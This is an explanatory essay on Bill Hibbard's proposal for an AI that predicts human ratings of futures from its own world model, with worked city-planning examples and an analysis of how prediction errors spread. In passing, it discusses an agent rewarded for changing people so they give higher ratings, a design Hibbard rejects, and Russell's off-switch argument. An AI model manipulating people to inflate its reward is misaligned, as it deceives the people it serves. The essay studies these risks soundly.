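# Using an AI agent's own world model to predict human responses: how accurate it must be and how it fails

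## What does it mean for an AI to consult its own model of people?

Value learning is AI research on inferring what people value from evidence instead of writing it down by hand. One proposal uses the model of the world that a capable AI would need anyway. People are part of the world, so if the model can predict how a person would answer a question, the AI can put the question to the person in the model. Bill Hibbard's 2012 paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* set out a design of this kind, which he expanded in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

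Suppose an AI agent must choose between two plans for a city of a million people. Under one plan, drivers pay a charge to enter the centre, and the money goes to buses. Under the other, the city widens its ring road. Each plan could turn out in many ways, and the agent has no time to ask every resident about each possible outcome. So it simulates both plans in its model of the city and its residents, shows the simulated residents the outcomes, and asks each of them for a rating between 0 and 1. It then picks the plan whose likely outcomes are rated best, without having consulted any actual residents.

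### Histories, utilities and discounting

In this field, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions to achieve something. Hibbard divides time into steps, and at each step the agent acts and then observes the result. A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, or any possible continuation of it, such as "bring in the charge, see traffic fall by a fifth, add buses, see ridership rise". The agent's world model, which Hibbard calls the environment model, is a learned program that takes a history and a proposed action and gives a probability for every observation that might follow.

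A utility function gives each possible history a number, which the agent tries to make large. Because the future is uncertain, the agent multiplies each number by the probability of its history and adds up the results. It also discounts later numbers, so they count for less. Hibbard explains this with money, since a dollar a year from now is worth a little less than a dollar today, which can earn interest.

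Suppose the ratings for the two city plans, averaged over the residents in the model, come out like this (the figures are invented):

| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2, if it goes well | Year 2, if it goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge and buses | 0.4 | 0.9 (probability 0.8) | 0.4 (probability 0.2) |
| Wider ring road | 0.6 | 0.7 (probability 0.5) | 0.3 (probability 0.5) |

The charge's expected rating in the second year is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and the road's is 0.50. If the second year counts nine tenths as much as the first, the charge scores 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 1.12 and the road 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 1.05, so the agent brings in the charge. If the second year counts only half as much, the road scores higher, at 0.85 to the charge's 0.80. Hibbard wants the discount factor close to 1 so that people's views of the long run count.

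In the book, Hibbard first fills in a table of this sort by hand. A robot police officer sees a hitman aim at a victim. Each man may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine outcomes. With Hibbard's values and probabilities, shooting at the hitman scores 0.764 and holding fire scores 0.36. He had to choose the value of each outcome himself, such as 0.2 for a dead victim and an unhurt hitman. That is feasible for nine outcomes but hopeless for the futures of a city, so the design takes these values from the people in the model.

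An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), illustrates the underlying idea with an everyday example. Hibbard cares about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he assumes they are resting in the kitchen, reasonably happy. He is judging their happiness from a mental model he built through observation. In the design for human values, the AI also asks the people in its model for their own opinions.

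### Why anyone would want this

People are bad at writing down what they value. Hibbard took this point from *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), which surveys the psychology of motivation and moral judgement. In its most striking example, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photo instead. Few of the men noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down.

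That experiment is weaker support than it looked in 2012. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computerised versions with 64 participants, measured their pupils, and asked them afterwards which swaps they had noticed. Participants had often noticed a swap without saying so, and their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap. So people may know their own choices better than the original result suggested.

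The case for the method can survive this, because it also rests on an analogy with translation. Linguists spent generations writing rules for translation, but programs built on those rules worked poorly, and programs that learned from large samples of real language did better. Hibbard expects the same to be true of values. People who cannot state a rule covering every case can still react to a particular case. His method relies on such reactions to one future at a time, including futures that nobody drafting a list of values would have thought of. The analogy is only suggestive, because a translation program can learn from sentences that people have already translated, but nobody has a collection of correctly valued futures.

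There are also too many possible futures for a city to poll its residents on each one. An agent with ten possible actions a month, and ten distinguishable results of each, faces a hundred possible futures after one month and a trillion after six. Hibbard compares the agent to a long-married couple, who know each other well enough to finish each other's sentences. He argues that once an agent has observed people for long enough, it too can predict their answers without waiting for them.

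The remaining reason is what Hibbard calls a chicken-and-egg problem. Learning human values accurately seems to take a powerful AI, but a powerful AI seems unsafe until it has those values. His solution is to split the work between two agents. The first only observes and builds the world model, taking no action in the world except to report it. The second then acts, using a utility function drawn from the finished model.

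Hibbard had argued that human values are part of the world, so an accurate world model includes them. In the *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research group, agreed that a sufficiently intelligent machine could learn what people value, but replied that being able to learn values does not give a machine the motivation to serve them. Consulting the model at least partly answers this objection. The designers write a procedure (ask, record the rating, average over people), and the agent's utility function is whatever the procedure returns. The designers don't have to know the values themselves, but they do have to trust the procedure and the model it runs on.

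### Neighbouring methods

The alternative is to ask real people, which is slow but can raise concerns the questioner never thought of. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study in participatory planning, participants discussed an urban project with language-model chat agents and raised worries about street trees failing to take root and about who would clear the leaves. The chat agents provided information, while the opinions came from the participants. In Hibbard's design the software provides both, so the agent can learn of a worry about tree roots only if its model already represents residents who would have it.

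Another approach infers values from behaviour. Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* treats behaviour as the ultimate source of information about human preferences. One version, inverse reinforcement learning, uses observed behaviour to infer a reward function, which is a utility function that scores single steps. A resident who drives to work every day may enjoy driving or may have no bus, so the inference needs an assumption about how choices depend on values. Hibbard compared the two designs in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019) and listed the lack of any reference to this research as a weakness of his own paper. His world model also learns about people by watching them, but his agent takes its score for a future from a predicted statement ("I'd give that future 0.7") rather than inferring it from what the person did.

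The most similar method is the reward model, which chatbot developers commonly use. People rate or compare a system's real outputs, and a neural network learns to predict the ratings that other outputs would get. Here too, a prediction replaces a person's answer. But a typical reward model takes an output and returns a score, without simulating a particular resident whom the agent could show next year's traffic or ask a follow-up question.

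### How much of it exists

Urban planners already use pieces of the method. The survey *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) describes a planning cycle in which software drafts a plan, simulates residents living with it, interviews them, and drafts again. *Spatial-Knowledge-Graph-Grounded LLM Agents for Neighborhood Livability Evaluation* (2026) reviews similar work on land use and travel.

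*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) is the closest example to the two city plans. In it, language models stood in for communities in Chicago and Houston and voted on 27 transit policies, each a combination of bus fare, sales tax and driver fee, with three possible levels for each. A conventional transport model calculated how each policy would change travel times and costs, and the language models only had to judge the results. Hibbard's book also separates predicting outcomes from judging them. His simulated respondents see the outcome and only rate it, so they don't have to guess what a policy will lead to, as real voters do.

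The language models' simulated votes broadly agreed with the transport model's rankings, but showed a stronger dislike of taxes. The comparison can't show whether this is an error, because it included no real vote, and Chicago residents may well dislike taxes more than the transport model's rankings imply. The language models also date from 2024 and are well behind current ones.

In Yan and colleagues' work, each language model answered for a whole community, whereas Hibbard wants a simulated respondent for every individual. The language models also learned about people from text, while his agent's world model learns from a history of actions and observations. A larger difference is that Hibbard's agent acts on the simulated answers, while Yan and colleagues offer theirs as an aid to planners, who can ignore them.

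An error in a single prediction can therefore change which plan the agent chooses. If residents would really give the successful charge 0.7, not the 0.9 in the table, the charge deserves a score of about 0.98, less than the road's 1.05, and the agent has chosen the worse plan. If the true figure were 0.85, the charge would still score higher than the road, so the error wouldn't change the choice. For any such agent, we need to know what must be true of its world model for the predicted answers to be good enough, and which errors affect its choices.

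### Predicted answers, real answers and values

In this method, "what people want" covers three things, any two of which can differ: the answer the world model predicts a person would give, the answer the person would really give, and what the person values.

A predicted answer can differ from the real one for ordinary reasons, such as unrepresentative evidence. Newspaper comments on the project in *Beyond the Townhall* were almost all negative, so a world model that had learned about the residents mainly from comment sections could easily predict hostility from people who feel none. More and better data can reduce such errors.

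The gap between what people really answer and what they value is harder to close, as in the well-documented case of Stockholm's congestion charge, which began as a trial in January 2006. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, followed opinion through six surveys between 2004 and 2011. Before the trial, about two thirds of the public opposed the charge. Traffic into and out of the charged zone then fell by around 22 per cent, 53 per cent voted that September to keep the charge, and by 2011 support stood at around 70 per cent. In 2005, an agent with a flawless model of Stockholm's residents would have correctly predicted that most would say no to the charge.

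Eliasson finds little evidence that residents changed their minds because they had been wrong about the facts. Their beliefs about how the charge would affect traffic changed only slightly over the years, while support rose in every group. Showing people an accurate future before asking them, as Hibbard's agent does, may therefore not be enough. Eliasson suggests that the public came to see the charge as a different kind of thing. He argues that people often have no settled attitude on a new issue and borrow one from something familiar, so "road toll" and "environmental charge" can draw different answers about the same scheme. An agent that predicted both answers perfectly would still have to choose which one to put in its utility function. Asking people later how their minds had changed wouldn't help much either, since they seem to have been unaware of more than half of the shift in their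 attitudes.

None of this proves that the later answer was the true one, because people also get used to things. Grassi and colleagues' participants are a clearer case. Many of them knew that the photo was wrong and explained their "choice" anyway, so an accurate prediction of their words would have included the explanation but not what they knew.

Hibbard concedes that a simulated respondent imagines a future rather than living it, and that human values do not meet the formal conditions for a utility function. But he argues that nearly everyone would rate human extinction close to the lowest possible value, however roughly the agent elicits the rating, so an agent that maximises the ratings will avoid extinction. This argument has some force for catastrophes on which almost everyone agrees, but it does not help with a congestion charge, where the same people gave opposite answers a few years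 apart.

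## How do simulated answers become a utility function?

An agent that maximises a utility function needs one number for each possible future. If its world model simulates a city, it must derive that number from a million residents, any of whom might answer the same question in several ways, in a world that the agent only partly observes. Hibbard's 2012 paper does this by taking a series of averages. His book explains the same equations more slowly, with a few changes.

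### Choosing a world model

The design starts with the agent that only learns. From all the programs that could serve as its world model, it picks the program q with the highest value of

P(h | q) × ρ(q)

where h is the history so far. P(h | q) is the probability that q would have produced the observations in h in response to the actions in h. The other factor, ρ(q), is the prior, a weight that each program has before the agent looks at any evidence, and it favours short programs. In the book it is 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves it. By Bayes' theorem, the program with the highest product is the most probable explanation of the history.

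Hibbard gives an example of the first factor. The agent has observed 1, 0, 1, and a candidate program gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. The program assigns this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Another program that lists "1, 0, 1" fits perfectly, with a probability of 1. If the list makes it three bits longer, its prior is an eighth as large, and its overall score is slightly lower, 0.125 against 0.128. Similarly, a transcript of everything a resident has ever said would fit the past perfectly, but a program that captures the pattern in her remarks can be much shorter, and only the pattern helps to predict what she would say about a future she has never discussed.

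The 2012 paper uses a steeper prior, 4^(−|q|), to keep the total weight of all programs at 1 or less. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so if every string counts as a program, weights of 2^(−n) add up to 1 at each length and to infinity over all lengths. The book switches to a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so weights of 2^(−n) also add up to 1 or less.

Listing the history also limits the search. With the book's prior, a program that lists all the observations in n bits scores 2^(−n). Any longer program must score less, so the agent only needs to try programs of up to n bits. Hibbard uses this to prove that the agent could find its model in finite time. But that time grows exponentially with the length of the history, so nobody could run this search on a real city.

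### Learning without acting

To predict how people respond to actions, the agent needs a history that includes actions, but it isn't allowed to act itself. So Hibbard has many surrogate agents act in its place. Each surrogate has roughly human-level ability and communicates with one person, in words and pictures. The surrogates have no contact with one another, so none can build a model of society. The learning agent watches these conversations, and also how people interact with each other and with physical objects, for as long as its designers choose, and then reports its model.

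Hibbard proves that this agent will report the model accurately and take no unintended action. The agent maximises only P(h | q) × ρ(q). The history is complete before the agent chooses a program, so the report can't change the history, and a false report can't raise the score. The agent doesn't predict the effects of its report, so those effects don't influence what it reports, even though the history may contain enough information to work out what people will do with the model. Hibbard says the result may seem obvious, but thinks it worth proving because unintended behaviour can be so subtle.

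In the proposition, "accurately" means that the agent reports the highest-scoring program, which may still be wrong about people. The proof also covers only an agent that carries out the search exactly, while any agent that engineers could build would have to approximate it. The chicken-and-egg problem also returns on a smaller scale, because the design needs a safe surrogate for every person before the learning can start. Hibbard relies on each surrogate knowing only one person, which limits the harm a surrogate could do to a society but not the harm it could do to the person it talks to.

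### Showing a respondent the future

Once the learning agent has reported, the acting agent takes over and works without surrogates. Its designers give it a list of the people whose values count. If someone on the list is too young to judge, a simulated parent or guardian answers instead.

The simplest procedure would be to ask each simulated person in a possible future how their life has been lately. Hibbard first describes this version but then rejects it, because it would reward the agent for changing people so that they give higher ratings. He therefore uses people as they are now as respondents, and they have to judge a future they haven't lived through.

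To show a simulated respondent a possible future, the agent runs two copies of its world model. One is set in the present and contains the respondent, and the other is set in the future she will rate. Suppose she takes the bus to work, and the future is the second year of the city's congestion charge. The agent asks for a rating, and she looks down her street. The agent detects the movement, turns the view in the second copy the same way, and sends her the sights and sounds of that street in year two. She might walk to the stop, read the timetable and ride into the centre. This continues until she gives a number between 0 and 1. She explores only a short stretch of time at the end of the simulated future, so the agent has to question her again about each later step.

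Hibbard's wording is somewhat unclear about what the person is rating. In some places it is their own life in a given future, and in others it is that whole future world. Someone who gains from the buses but worries about shopkeepers in the centre could give the two different ratings, so the designers would have to decide beforehand which one the agent should ask for.

None of this requires anyone to know how the model represents her. The model has learned from conversations and images, so it can take questions and pictures as input and give replies as output, and the acting agent uses the same channels as the surrogates did. The agent tracks the model's internal states to work out how probable each run is, but it doesn't have to find the part of the program that holds her opinion of buses. When he wrote the book, Hibbard knew of no way to extract people's values from a learned model except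 through these inputs and outputs.

Hibbard's earlier paper on model-based utility functions requires more from the designers. They must describe the things they care about, such as a particular person's health, and the agent looks for something in its learned model that fits the description. If nothing fits, the agent fails. The later design still depends on finding each listed person in the model, but that person then does the judging.

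### From many answers to one number

The world model is partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Call the answer at the end of a run w. The rating that person d gives to a future state of the world z, when asked in a present state s, is (in simplified notation)

r(d, s, z) = Σ P(run | s) × w(run) ÷ Σ P(run | s)

Both sums cover only the runs that end in an answer within a reasonable time limit. The agent multiplies each possible answer by its probability, adds the results, and divides by the total probability of getting an answer. If the bus passenger says 0.8 in 50% of the runs, 0.4 in 30% and nothing in the other 20%, her rating is (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) ÷ 0.8 = 0.65. The division keeps silence from counting as a rating of 0. But if she sometimes turns away from a terrible future without answering, those runs don't lower that future's score.

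The agent also doesn't know exactly what state the world is in when it asks. The passenger may have just lost her job, for example. So it averages her rating over the present states that fit the history, weighting each by its probability:

r(d, z) = Σ P(s | h, q) × r(d, s, z)

Next comes the average over the N people on the list:

u(z) = Σ f(r(d, z)) ÷ N

Here f is a function that keeps rising from 0 to 1, but less and less steeply, as the square root does. With the square root, raising someone's rating from 0.09 to 0.16 adds 0.10 to the sum, while raising someone else's from 0.81 to 0.88 adds only about 0.04. The agent therefore gains more by helping people who rate a future low. Hibbard took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst off. He considered having the agent maximise only the lowest rating, but one inconsolable person could then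 keep the score low whatever the agent did. He describes f as a compromise, comparable to progressive taxation, and called it "a hack" in his 2019 article.

Keeping every rating between 0 and 1 is meant to work like "one person, one vote", although Hibbard concedes that adding different people's ratings has no rigorous basis. A resident who rates every future the same has no effect on the agent's choice, and a resident who uses the whole scale has more influence than one who stays between 0.4 and 0.6, even if both care equally.

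One average remains. A possible future history h′ contains only what the agent would do and observe, and several states of the world may fit it:

u(h′) = Σ P(z | h′, q) × u(z)

Another example in the book shows where such weights come from. A program with hidden states can produce the same three observations by two routes, one with a probability of 0.2 and the other with 0.024. After seeing the observations, the agent assigns the first route a probability of 0.2 ÷ 0.224, or about 0.89, and the second about 0.11. It can't tell which route the world took, so it weights both by these probabilities.

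With u in hand, the agent plans by alternating between two rules:

v(h) = u(h) + γ × the highest v(ha) over all actions a

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

Here ha is the history h followed by the action a, and hao adds the observation o. Discounting by γ and weighting by probability work as in the earlier comparison of the charge and the ring road, which needed only one decision. Over a longer period, the agent must also work out what it would do after each result, such as adding buses if ridership rises.

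### Three residents and two plans

The city example can now go through the whole calculation, with new invented figures and only one year to rate. Under the charge, the agent expects to see traffic fall and bus ridership rise. Those observations fit two states of the world. In one, with a probability of 0.8, a nurse who drives to night shifts pays the charge herself. In the other, with a probability of 0.2, her hospital pays it. Under the road plan, only one state matters. After averaging over possible answers and present states, the agent has these ratings:

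| Respondent | Charge, nurse pays | Charge, hospital pays | Wider ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus passenger | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Shopkeeper | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Night nurse | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Plain average | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Average of square roots | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

If the nurse pays, the square roots are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.70. If the hospital pays, they are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.87. The charge's utility is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.87 = 0.73. The road's square roots are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, for a utility of 0.77, so the agent widens the road.

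Without f, the charge would have won by 0.61 (0.8 × 0.57 + 0.2 × 0.75) to 0.59. Everyone's ratings are the same in both calculations, so the choice of f decides whether two residents' gains outweigh the nurse's loss. The designers make that choice without input from the simulated residents.

It also matters when the agent applies f, the square root. It averages over its uncertainty about the nurse's answer before taking the square root, and over its uncertainty about the future afterwards. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to her rating a particular future 0.09 or 0.81. Her contribution to the sum is then √0.45, or about 0.67. If instead the future has two equally likely versions, and she would certainly rate one 0.09 and the other 0.81, her contribution is (0.3 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.60. The agent is therefore cautious when it is unsure what will happen to her, but not when it is unsure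 how she would rate it.

### What Hibbard cannot prove

The proposition about the learning agent has no counterpart for the acting agent. Hibbard writes that he cannot prove the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but he extends his argument about human extinction to any unintended action that a large majority of people abhor. This argument depends on the agent accurately predicting both outcomes and ratings, which the book explicitly assumes.

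Even with perfect predictions, Hibbard's argument depends on the agent having a tolerable alternative. With the square root as f, a future that 60 per cent of people rate 0 and the rest rate 1 scores 0.40, while a future that everyone rates 0.15 scores 0.39. If those were the only options, the agent would choose the first, which most people abhor. The argument is stronger when some available future is acceptable to nearly everyone, because the agent would then reject any future that a large majority rates low.

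The equations also require more computation than the universe could supply, as Hibbard acknowledges in the book. He suggests sampling the model's possible runs instead of adding up all of them, and splitting the model into parts, so that a conversation with one resident needn't involve simulating the whole city. He also proposes that the designers estimate the model's errors and hand over to the acting agent only once those errors fall below a set threshold. But he rates the prospects of proving the design ethical as "very low", and considers its complexity a weakness because a complex proposal probably contains mistakes. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015), Hibbard concludes that safety may have to rest on statistical confidence levels instead of logical proofs. Those confidence levels give weaker assurance than proofs, and can be no more reliable than the evidence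 about how often the model is wrong.

### Russell's three principles

*Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* (Hobson, 2012) reported that the Singularity Institute had given the 2012 paper a prize for work on the dangers of AI. By 2019 Hibbard thought the paper was largely forgotten, but he saw Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* as a vindication of its ideas. Russell's book proposes three principles: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

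Hibbard matches his design to each of these. His acting agent maximises a sum of people's modelled ratings. It has no information about their preferences until the learning agent has built a model from interactions with people and the rest of the world. He also finds agreement on details. Russell suggests that a machine could in principle learn a separate model of each person's preferences, and Hibbard's design has a model of every individual. Russell also suggests that people could judge possible future lives by watching films of those lives, though Hibbard prefers interactive exploration.

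Hibbard's design closely matches Russell's first principle. The third principle covers more kinds of evidence than Hibbard's utility function uses directly, because his agent learns from all sorts of behaviour but scores a future only by what people would say about it. The designs differ most on the second principle. Hibbard's agent is uncertain about preferences while it learns but has a definite utility function by the time it acts, whereas Russell wants the machine to remain uncertain while it acts.

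Hibbard disputes part of this contrast in his article. Russell advises always leaving some probability, however small, on any preference that is logically possible, and Hibbard replies that his agent does so through Bayesian logic. The prior does give every program some weight, but the learning agent then keeps only the best program. If that program has no state in which the nurse cares about driving alone at night, the acting agent gives that possibility no weight. The book mentions an alternative that would sum over every program, weighted by its prior and its fit to the history. The sum has infinitely many terms, so an agent could only approximate it.

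In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that a machine could average over people's possible preferences and pursue the average as a fixed objective only if it could never learn more about what they want. If more evidence may arrive, the machine should take account of what it could still find out. He models this as an "assistance game", in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them and learns about them as the two interact. Under the game's assumptions, a robot that is uncertain about the person's preferences never has a reason to stop the person from switching it off.

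Hibbard's formula for r(d, z) takes such an average. Suppose the model is unsure whether the night nurse minds the charge a lot or hardly at all. An agent in Russell's game could see the benefit of asking her before the city commits. Hibbard's agent could also use her reply, because it relearns its model periodically, perhaps at every step. But while it plans, it holds the weights on her possible values fixed, so it sees no benefit in asking the real nurse.

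## How accurate must the answers be, and how do errors spread?

An error in the nurse's predicted rating directly affects the agent's choice. Hibbard does not specify how small the world model's errors must be before the acting agent takes over, but we can calculate the accuracy each stage needs from his formulas. Calculations without a named source apply ordinary algebra to those formulas and do not come from the literature. The figures in the city examples are invented.

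### One person's rating

The bus passenger in the earlier example gave no answer in 20 per cent of the runs, and the agent arrived at a rating of 0.65 from the rest. Suppose the future upset her in the silent runs, and she would have rated it 0.1 if someone had pressed her. Her rating should then be 0.54, so the agent has overrated this future by 0.11. In general,

error = share of runs without an answer × (average answer given − average answer withheld)

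If the silent runs are like the others, the two averages are equal and the missing answers don't bias the rating. The agent can't check this, because it has no answers from those runs. Those answers would lie between 0 and 1, so the passenger's true rating could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.72. The width of that range equals the share of silent runs. To know a rating to within 0.01, whatever the reason for the silence, the agent needs an answer in about 99 per cent of runs.

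Dividing by the probability of an answer also hides how often someone refuses. Suppose the wider ring road would go through a resident's house. In 95 per cent of the runs she refuses to discuss it, and in the other 5 per cent she gives a resigned 0.6. Her rating is then 0.6 and counts as much as that of a neighbour who says 0.6 every time. If she never answers, the formula divides zero by zero, so the designers need a separate rule for that case.

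People who hesitate cause a similar problem, because the agent counts only answers that arrive within a time limit. Hibbard notes that quick, intuitive values can differ from those people reach by slow, deliberate thought. A short limit would capture mostly the quick, intuitive values. The designers could lengthen the limit and check whether the ratings change, although this would not help with people who refuse to answer.

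Next, the agent averages the passenger's rating over the states the world might be in now. Suppose she would rate the future 0.3 if she had just lost her job and 0.7 otherwise. If the real chance that she has lost it is 10 per cent and the model's estimate is 5 per cent, her average rating comes out 0.02 too high. The error can't exceed the misplaced probability times the range of her ratings. That range is at most 1, so misplacing 1 per cent of the probability changes her average rating by at most 0.01. The same limit applies when the agent later averages over the states that a future world might be in.

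### Averaging over the population

If the predicted rating for each person is typically off by 0.2, in either direction, and the errors are independent, they largely cancel in the average. The typical error in the average is then 0.2 divided by the square root of the number of people, or 0.002 for 10,000 people. But if the model also overestimates everyone's rating of a future by 0.05, the average is 0.05 too high, however many people are included.

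Most real errors probably fall between these extremes. If the errors have a typical size σ and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in an average over N people is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

If each simulated resident's error has a standard deviation of σ = 0.2 and the correlation between any two residents' errors is 0.01, the standard deviation of the error in their average never falls below 0.02. The average of a million such residents is therefore no more accurate than the average of 100 whose errors are independent.

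Hibbard writes that averaging over many people acts as "a sort of low-pass filter" on the inconsistencies in how real people assign values. This is true of moods and slips that differ from person to person, but averaging doesn't remove influences that people share. Hibbard also observes that people's values depend on how recent experience has primed them, and a news story about a bus crash can prime a whole city on the same morning. Averaging is even less suited to the model's own errors, because a single program represents all the residents. If it has learned the wrong thing about how drivers react to charges, it will be wrong about every driver.

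More simulated answers can make such an error harder to see. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) illustrates this with a question whose true average is 0.4 and simulated average is 0.6. With up to about six simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. With about 18 or more, it is narrow but excludes the true average. With a million, the usual formula would give a margin of error of about 0.001 around an average that is wrong by 0.2.

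Asking the same simulated person repeatedly has the same weakness. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two language models predict how respondents to American election surveys had voted, five times for each respondent. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same vote all five times for more than 99 per cent of respondents, so repeating the prediction did little to remove its mistakes. Qi and colleagues also prove that the error in a group's vote share can't be larger after averaging the runs than in the worst single run, but it can be if each person's majority answer is used instead. Hibbard's formula averages, so this guarantee applies to it. In their data, though, the two methods never differed by more than 1.5 percentage points for any group.

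The agent could instead consult several different models. Hibbard's book mentions a sum over every program, which would do this on a vast scale. The benefit depends on the programs making different mistakes. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen language models on 961 survey questions. It measured each model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would predict the result equally well. The best model was worth 23 people. If the models' errors had been unrelated, all sixteen together would have been worth 207, but the best weighted combination reached only 25. The paper suggests that the models miss the same information because they draw on largely the same public record. Programs that all learned from a single history of one city would have even more in common.

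### What cancels when the agent compares futures

To choose a plan, the agent only needs to know which one scores highest. If the model overstates the utility of every future by 0.05, every plan's score rises by 0.05 and the agent makes the same choice.

A bias towards one kind of future can change the agent's choice. In the example with the three residents, the plain averages were 0.61 for the charge and 0.59 for the road. Suppose the simulated residents are 0.05 too enthusiastic about anything newly built, perhaps because the model learned about construction from promotional material. The road then scores 0.64, so the agent widens it. The 0.05 error changes the choice because the plans were only 0.02 apart. If no utility is wrong by more than ε, the agent can prefer the worse of two futures only when their true utilities are within 2ε of each other.

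The effect of correlated errors depends on which errors are correlated. Averaging over people reduces the error less when the model's errors about different people are correlated, but correlated errors about two futures partly cancel when the futures are compared. If the model's typical error on each future is 0.05, the typical error in the difference between them is 0.07 when the errors are uncorrelated, 0.03 when their correlation is 0.8, and zero when it is 1.

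Bang and colleagues give formulas for two closely related effects. Averaging two equally good models whose errors have a correlation of ρ multiplies their worth in respondents by 2 ÷ (1 + ρ). If one model instead predicts the answers to two related questions, and the real answer to one is known, adding the predicted difference to that real answer multiplies the model's worth on the other question by 1 ÷ (2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is now the correlation between its errors on the two questions. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging in a second model adds 11 per cent to the worth, while using the real answer multiplies it by 2.5. A world model that is wrong about people in a consistent way may therefore compare similar futures quite well. This is less promising for comparing the two city plans, because residents could easily have different attitudes to a new charge and a new road, and the model's errors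 could differ between them.

### How the function f changes the errors

This cancelling assumes that the agent averages the ratings directly, but Hibbard's agent first applies a function f to each rating. If f is the square root, even a bias that is the same for every person and every future can change the agent's choice.

Suppose half the residents would rate one future 0.04 and the other half 0.64, while everyone would rate an alternative 0.26. The square roots average 0.50 for the first future and 0.51 for the alternative, so the agent should pick the alternative. Adding 0.05 to every rating changes the averages to 0.57 and 0.56, so the agent picks the first future instead. The addition raises the square roots of the lowest ratings most, because the square root function is steepest there.

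A model can also predict the population's average rating perfectly and still lead the agent to the wrong future. Suppose future A divides the city, while future B leaves everyone mildly dissatisfied:

| | Half the people | The other half | Plain average | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A, true ratings | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.632 |
| Future A, predicted ratings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.707 |
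| Future B, true and predicted | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.671 |

B is the better choice under the true ratings. But the model can't distinguish people who would hate A from people who would love it, so it predicts that everyone would rate A 0.5, and the agent chooses A. f can't protect the people who would hate A because their low ratings don't appear in the predictions. A test that compared predicted and real averages would have found no error.

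The agent chooses correctly only if the model predicts more than three quarters of the real gap between the two halves. If it predicted exactly three quarters, with 0.2 for one half and 0.8 for the other, A and B would tie at 0.671.

Predictors often fall short of this for a statistical reason. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) explains that a predictor with noisy or limited data makes the smallest errors if it pulls its predictions towards the common cases. *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact* (2021) describes this effect in estimates of household wealth from satellite images, which were too high for the poor and too low for the rich. An agent that used such estimates to direct help to the poorest would underestimate how much they needed it.

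In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found that digital twins' answers also varied less than people's. Digital twins are language models that are given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. Their answers had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones. A predictor that minimises squared error and has a correlation of 0.2 with the truth makes predictions with only a fifth of the real spread. For future A, the predictions would be around 0.42 and 0.58, which is far from enough.

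Part of this problem comes from the order of the steps in Hibbard's formula. Suppose the model can't tell the two halves apart and gives each person an even chance of answering 0.1 or 0.9. The formula averages those answers to 0.5 and then takes the square root. If the agent took the square roots first, A would get the correct score, 0.632. But the new order would also lower the score of a resident who actually answers 0.1 on some days and 0.9 on others, and the designers may not want to count inconsistency as hardship. The change also helps only if the model's odds reflect its uncertainty. If the model predicted 0.5 for everyone with certainty, changing the order would not change the score.

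Predictions can also be too scattered. Suppose everyone would really rate a future 0.5, but the model predicts 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The plain average is still right, but the square roots average 0.69 instead of 0.71. If the true rating is 0.2 and the predictions are 0 or 0.4, the square roots average 0.32 instead of 0.45. Adding more people doesn't remove either error. Hibbard's remark about the low-pass filter, which he made before introducing f, holds only for the plain average.

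The same model can understate some differences between people and exaggerate others. The digital twins differed too little from one another, but Qi and colleagues found that the gap between men and women in Claude's predicted votes was about three times the real gap. Claude's error for the whole electorate was never more than 3.1 percentage points, because the errors for men and women partly cancelled. When a model predicts ratings, understating the differences between people raises the score of a divisive future, and exaggerating them lowers it. Designers therefore can't tell from accurate averages alone whether the model's scores are too high or too low.

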